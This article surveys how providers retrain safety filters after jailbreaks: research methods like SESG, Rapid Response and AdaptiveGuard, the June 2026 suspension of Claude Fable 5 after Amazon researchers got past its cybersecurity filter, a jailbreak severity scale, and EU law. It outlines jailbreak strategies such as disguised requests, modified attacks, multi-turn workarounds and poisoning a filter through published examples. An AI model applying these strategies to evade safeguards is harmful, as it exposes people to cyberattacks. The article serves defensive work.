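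SESG runs the current filter on each new example eight times. It keeps every example that the filter gets wrong at least once or judges with low confidence, along with a sample of the easy ones. In a repair for requests about gambling, the filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless requests when trained on both hard and easy examples, compared with 8.8% when trained only on hard ones.

The retrained filter must reach an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new examples. If it scores 90 or higher but still fails the test, SESG trains it further on its mistakes. After two failed rounds, people take over. The five-point limit is generous, because five updates could each lower the score on the same earlier threat by five points. In practice, scores on earlier threats hardly fell.

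### Releasing the repaired filter

A test set may not reveal false alarms among ordinary users, so a cautious provider would first apply the new filter to a small share of traffic. Suppose a service with 10 million conversations a day starts with 1% of them, or 100,000. If the old filter flags 0.05% of conversations and the new one flags 0.1%, daily flags in that group rise from about 50 to about 100, far more than chance would explain.

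A problem that affects a small group can still be hard to see in the total. If 200 of the 100,000 conversations are fiction and the new filter wrongly blocks 5% of them, it adds only ten flags to the usual 50. The provider would have to count fiction separately to notice. It could also start with a shadow deployment, which would avoid blocking the novelist but leave the workaround open for longer.

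Ming and colleagues report that retraining no longer limits how quickly Sangfor can repair its filter. The limits are now how quickly new threats surface and how quickly updates pass release review. The filter has only 1.7 billion parameters, and retraining a larger one would take more time or more processors. SESG repaired the filter against 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were also weak in that language. It also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't repair a filter against a workaround that develops over a long conversation.

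Each repair helped mainly with the threat it was meant for. Over five repairs for other threats, the filter's F1 on requests disguised in mathematical notation rose only from 58.0 to 68.7. After a repair for that disguise, it rose to 97.0. So a provider that repairs its filter quickly will still be exposed to the next new method.

### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of repairing a filter from very few examples. It assumes that a provider can't stop every new workaround but can recognise a successful one afterwards and block others like it.

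The researchers used six kinds of attack against three language models, each protected by the prompt filter Llama Guard 2. For each kind, they took a successful example and asked another language model to summarise its strategy, then imitate it with different harmful requests. This produced 1,000 imitations of each kind. They retrained the filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts from WildChat, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

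Repairing the filter with one observed example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of new attacks of the same form by 99.6%. The success rate of modified attacks, such as a request hidden in a different code from the one the filter had seen, fell by 93.6%. If 500 of 1,000 attacks of each type had worked before the repair, about two of the familiar ones and 32 of the modified ones would still work. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly.

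When the researchers retrained the filter on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added all the imitations. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though not consistently.

Peng and colleagues compared retraining with four other methods. In one, the system blocked any prompt that matched text patterns written by a language model. With one example of each attack to work from, the model wrote patterns that cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against modified ones. Such patterns could make a good temporary block, since many people will copy a published workaround unchanged and the provider doesn't have to retrain anything.

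The test probably makes repair look easier than it is. The researchers chose the modifications themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until it got past the repaired filter. The provider must also notice a successful attack before it can repair the filter, and it won't if its offline review misses the same kinds of harm as its live filter. The rise in refusals may be small partly because it was measured on WildChat, which the repaired filter had been trained on and the original probably had not.

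Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single answer can cause substantial harm. Offline monitoring has the same limit.

### Filters that look for their own mistakes

Later researchers have tried to shorten the wait for somebody to report a workaround. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small filter that treats unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks. It measures how far a prompt is from the safe or unsafe examples it was trained on:

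d<sub>c</sub>(x) = √[(f(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)]

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the filter uses to represent the prompt x, and μ<sub>c</sub> is the average of these lists for class c, either safe or unsafe. The matrix Σ describes how the numbers normally vary, so a difference counts for more in numbers that vary little across the training prompts. If the prompt is too far from both averages, the filter updates a small part of its weights.

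AdaptiveGuard detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks in its developers' tests. It took a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. It also kept a median F1 of 85% on familiar prompts.

The method depends on attacks looking unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it detected nothing new and so never adapted. On four other threats, it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unfamiliar. They were comparing it with their own system, but this weakness follows from the method's design. The method could also mistake harmless text for an attack, such as a nurse's abbreviated notes, which may be far from the training examples.

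*DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter continuously against a model that keeps generating new attacks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine tests, more than the other filters in the comparison, but this figure does not account for false alarms. This training could close a gap before anyone reports it, if the attacking model finds the gap first.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches the web for published workarounds and adds them to its knowledge bases. It detected 93.9% of attacks in a test with ten attack strategies. An automatic search can react to a new publication at any hour, but attackers could publish misleading examples for it to collect. Sangfor requires a person to confirm every new threat, partly to stop anyone from corrupting its filter's training this way.

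### Fable 5's suspension and repair

Anthropic took much longer than Sangfor's 16 hours to repair Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June 2026, and had to negotiate with the US government during the repair. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way around the filter and got Fable to identify flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

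Amazon shared the report with government officials on Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.

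The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

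In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department most likely used its power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely clearly counts as an export.

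Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July.

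The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Modified versions of it may succeed more often, as they did in *Rapid Response*. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and repaired safeguards. Anthropic says they found both "extraordinarily strong", which suggests that the original filter had no general weakness.

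### Whether there was a serious flaw

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find these flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

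David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's reasons. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In a statement that Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further motive in its title. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

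This last argument is a partial answer to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If Haiku can reproduce what Amazon's researchers obtained, those results gave an attacker little. But Fable can do things Haiku cannot, and officials could reasonably worry that the same technique would get Fable to do some of them. In a later review, Anthropic found no sign that it did.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the security researcher who thought Fable was doing legitimate defensive work. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she adds that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn Fable's output into test scripts. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the order. They argued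 that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" at it. Their letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding than Moussouris's account, because she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic could block the technique with the new classifier, but the extra false alarms in routine coding are the kind of drawback she predicted. After Fable returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

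The evidence suggests that the flaw was minor and that suspending the model worldwide was excessive. The government has a better case that Anthropic should have responded faster. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic had seen a demonstration by 12 June, so it might have offered a temporary block while the two sides studied the report. That would have inconvenienced some programmers, but much less than losing the model for almost three weeks.

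### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how severe Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | Example of a low score |
|---|---|---|
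| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Widely available models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets and tasks | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs less effort and skill to use it | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

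The total places the jailbreak in one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is informational regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if, for example, the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the provider can't repair the filter soon.

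A jailbreak's score can change over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high for capability gain, but revealing it now scores zero because every scanner detects it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would also be informational, since weaker models could do the same. An official who thought it gave attackers even a slight advantage would score capability gain at 1 and go on to the other axes, where a simple, widely discussed technique could score highly. The scale would therefore narrow the dispute to a question testers can investigate. It wouldn't settle which tools to compare, or how much weight to give abilities that the jailbreak might unlock but nobody has yet demonstrated.

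Adding the scores can also rank jailbreaks badly. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that helps experts attack many kinds of system might score 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 9. A famous trick that gives attackers very little might score 1, 3, 4 and 4 on the same axes, a total of 12. Under the rules, reviewers could raise the secret technique's level but could not lower the famous trick's. The secret technique's score could also rise suddenly if somebody published it.

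Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Those ratings don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair requirements for federal agencies on them. The CJS scale has a similar gap, since the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

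The article also questions whether the public will trust a scale run by companies that grade their own models. It suggests handing the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader score for weaknesses in AI systems. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the companies do have a conflict of interest, because scoring a finding as informational lets them avoid both an urgent repair and bad publicity.

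*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, proposes different axes for the government to use. They include the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of request it works on and how widely available it is. The paper replaces ease of weaponisation with an axis for whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. This axis would help with repairs, because a filter that reads one exchange at a time may need more than new training examples to stop a jailbreak that develops over many turns.

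### Who should find and repair the failures

An on-call team shortens the wait before a repair starts, but it is expensive. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before accounting for holidays and illness. The team also needs people who can reproduce an attack and others who can retrain the filter. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which few smaller providers could do.

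A bug bounty brings in people with ideas that the provider's staff may not have had, and gives them a reason to report a workaround instead of publishing or selling it. Anthropic opened one for cybersecurity jailbreaks when Fable returned. But bounties produce many weak or duplicate reports, so they work best when a team is ready to sort the reports. They also help only if honest researchers find the same weaknesses before attackers do.

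Government testers can compare several companies' models. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the US National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other models before officials choose a response. Under that process, officials might have learned how weaker models performed before deciding to restrict Fable in June. Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and safeguards, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, and companies may share less with testers if a report could lead to a shutdown.

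Shared standards make it easier for companies to explain a finding to one another. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among the forum's members on when a model's hacking abilities require stronger safeguards. Standards don't repair a filter, though, and competing companies may be slow to agree on the details. Relationships between companies can also be complicated. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, reported the jailbreak to the government and is helping to write the severity scale.

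Companies that build apps on somebody else's model often buy their filter too. A supplier can spread the cost of repairs across its customers, and one customer's report can improve the filter for the others. When a bank noticed that Sangfor's filter was letting through requests for help with gambling, Sangfor could use those requests to train the next version. But the buyer has to wait for that version and depends on the supplier's tests to reveal false alarms among the buyer's users. The buyer may also need rules that no other customer wants. Yang and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose chatbot has to refuse requests for help with dodging tolls. A general-purpose filter is unlikely to have a category for such requests.

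### Legal duties

The June order was largely unrelated to any standing duty to repair filters. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the US government for acting without notice or published criteria. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and consistent standards, and called on Congress to write them into law.

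The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires their providers to:

- evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
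- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a researcher reports a jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm, the provider would not normally have to file an incident report, but it would still have to assess and reduce any systemic risk. The Act sets no deadline for repairing a filter.

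Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments to reduce the risk. European officials could also take a model off the market, but their procedure gives the provider more opportunity to propose a repair than Anthropic had on 12 June.
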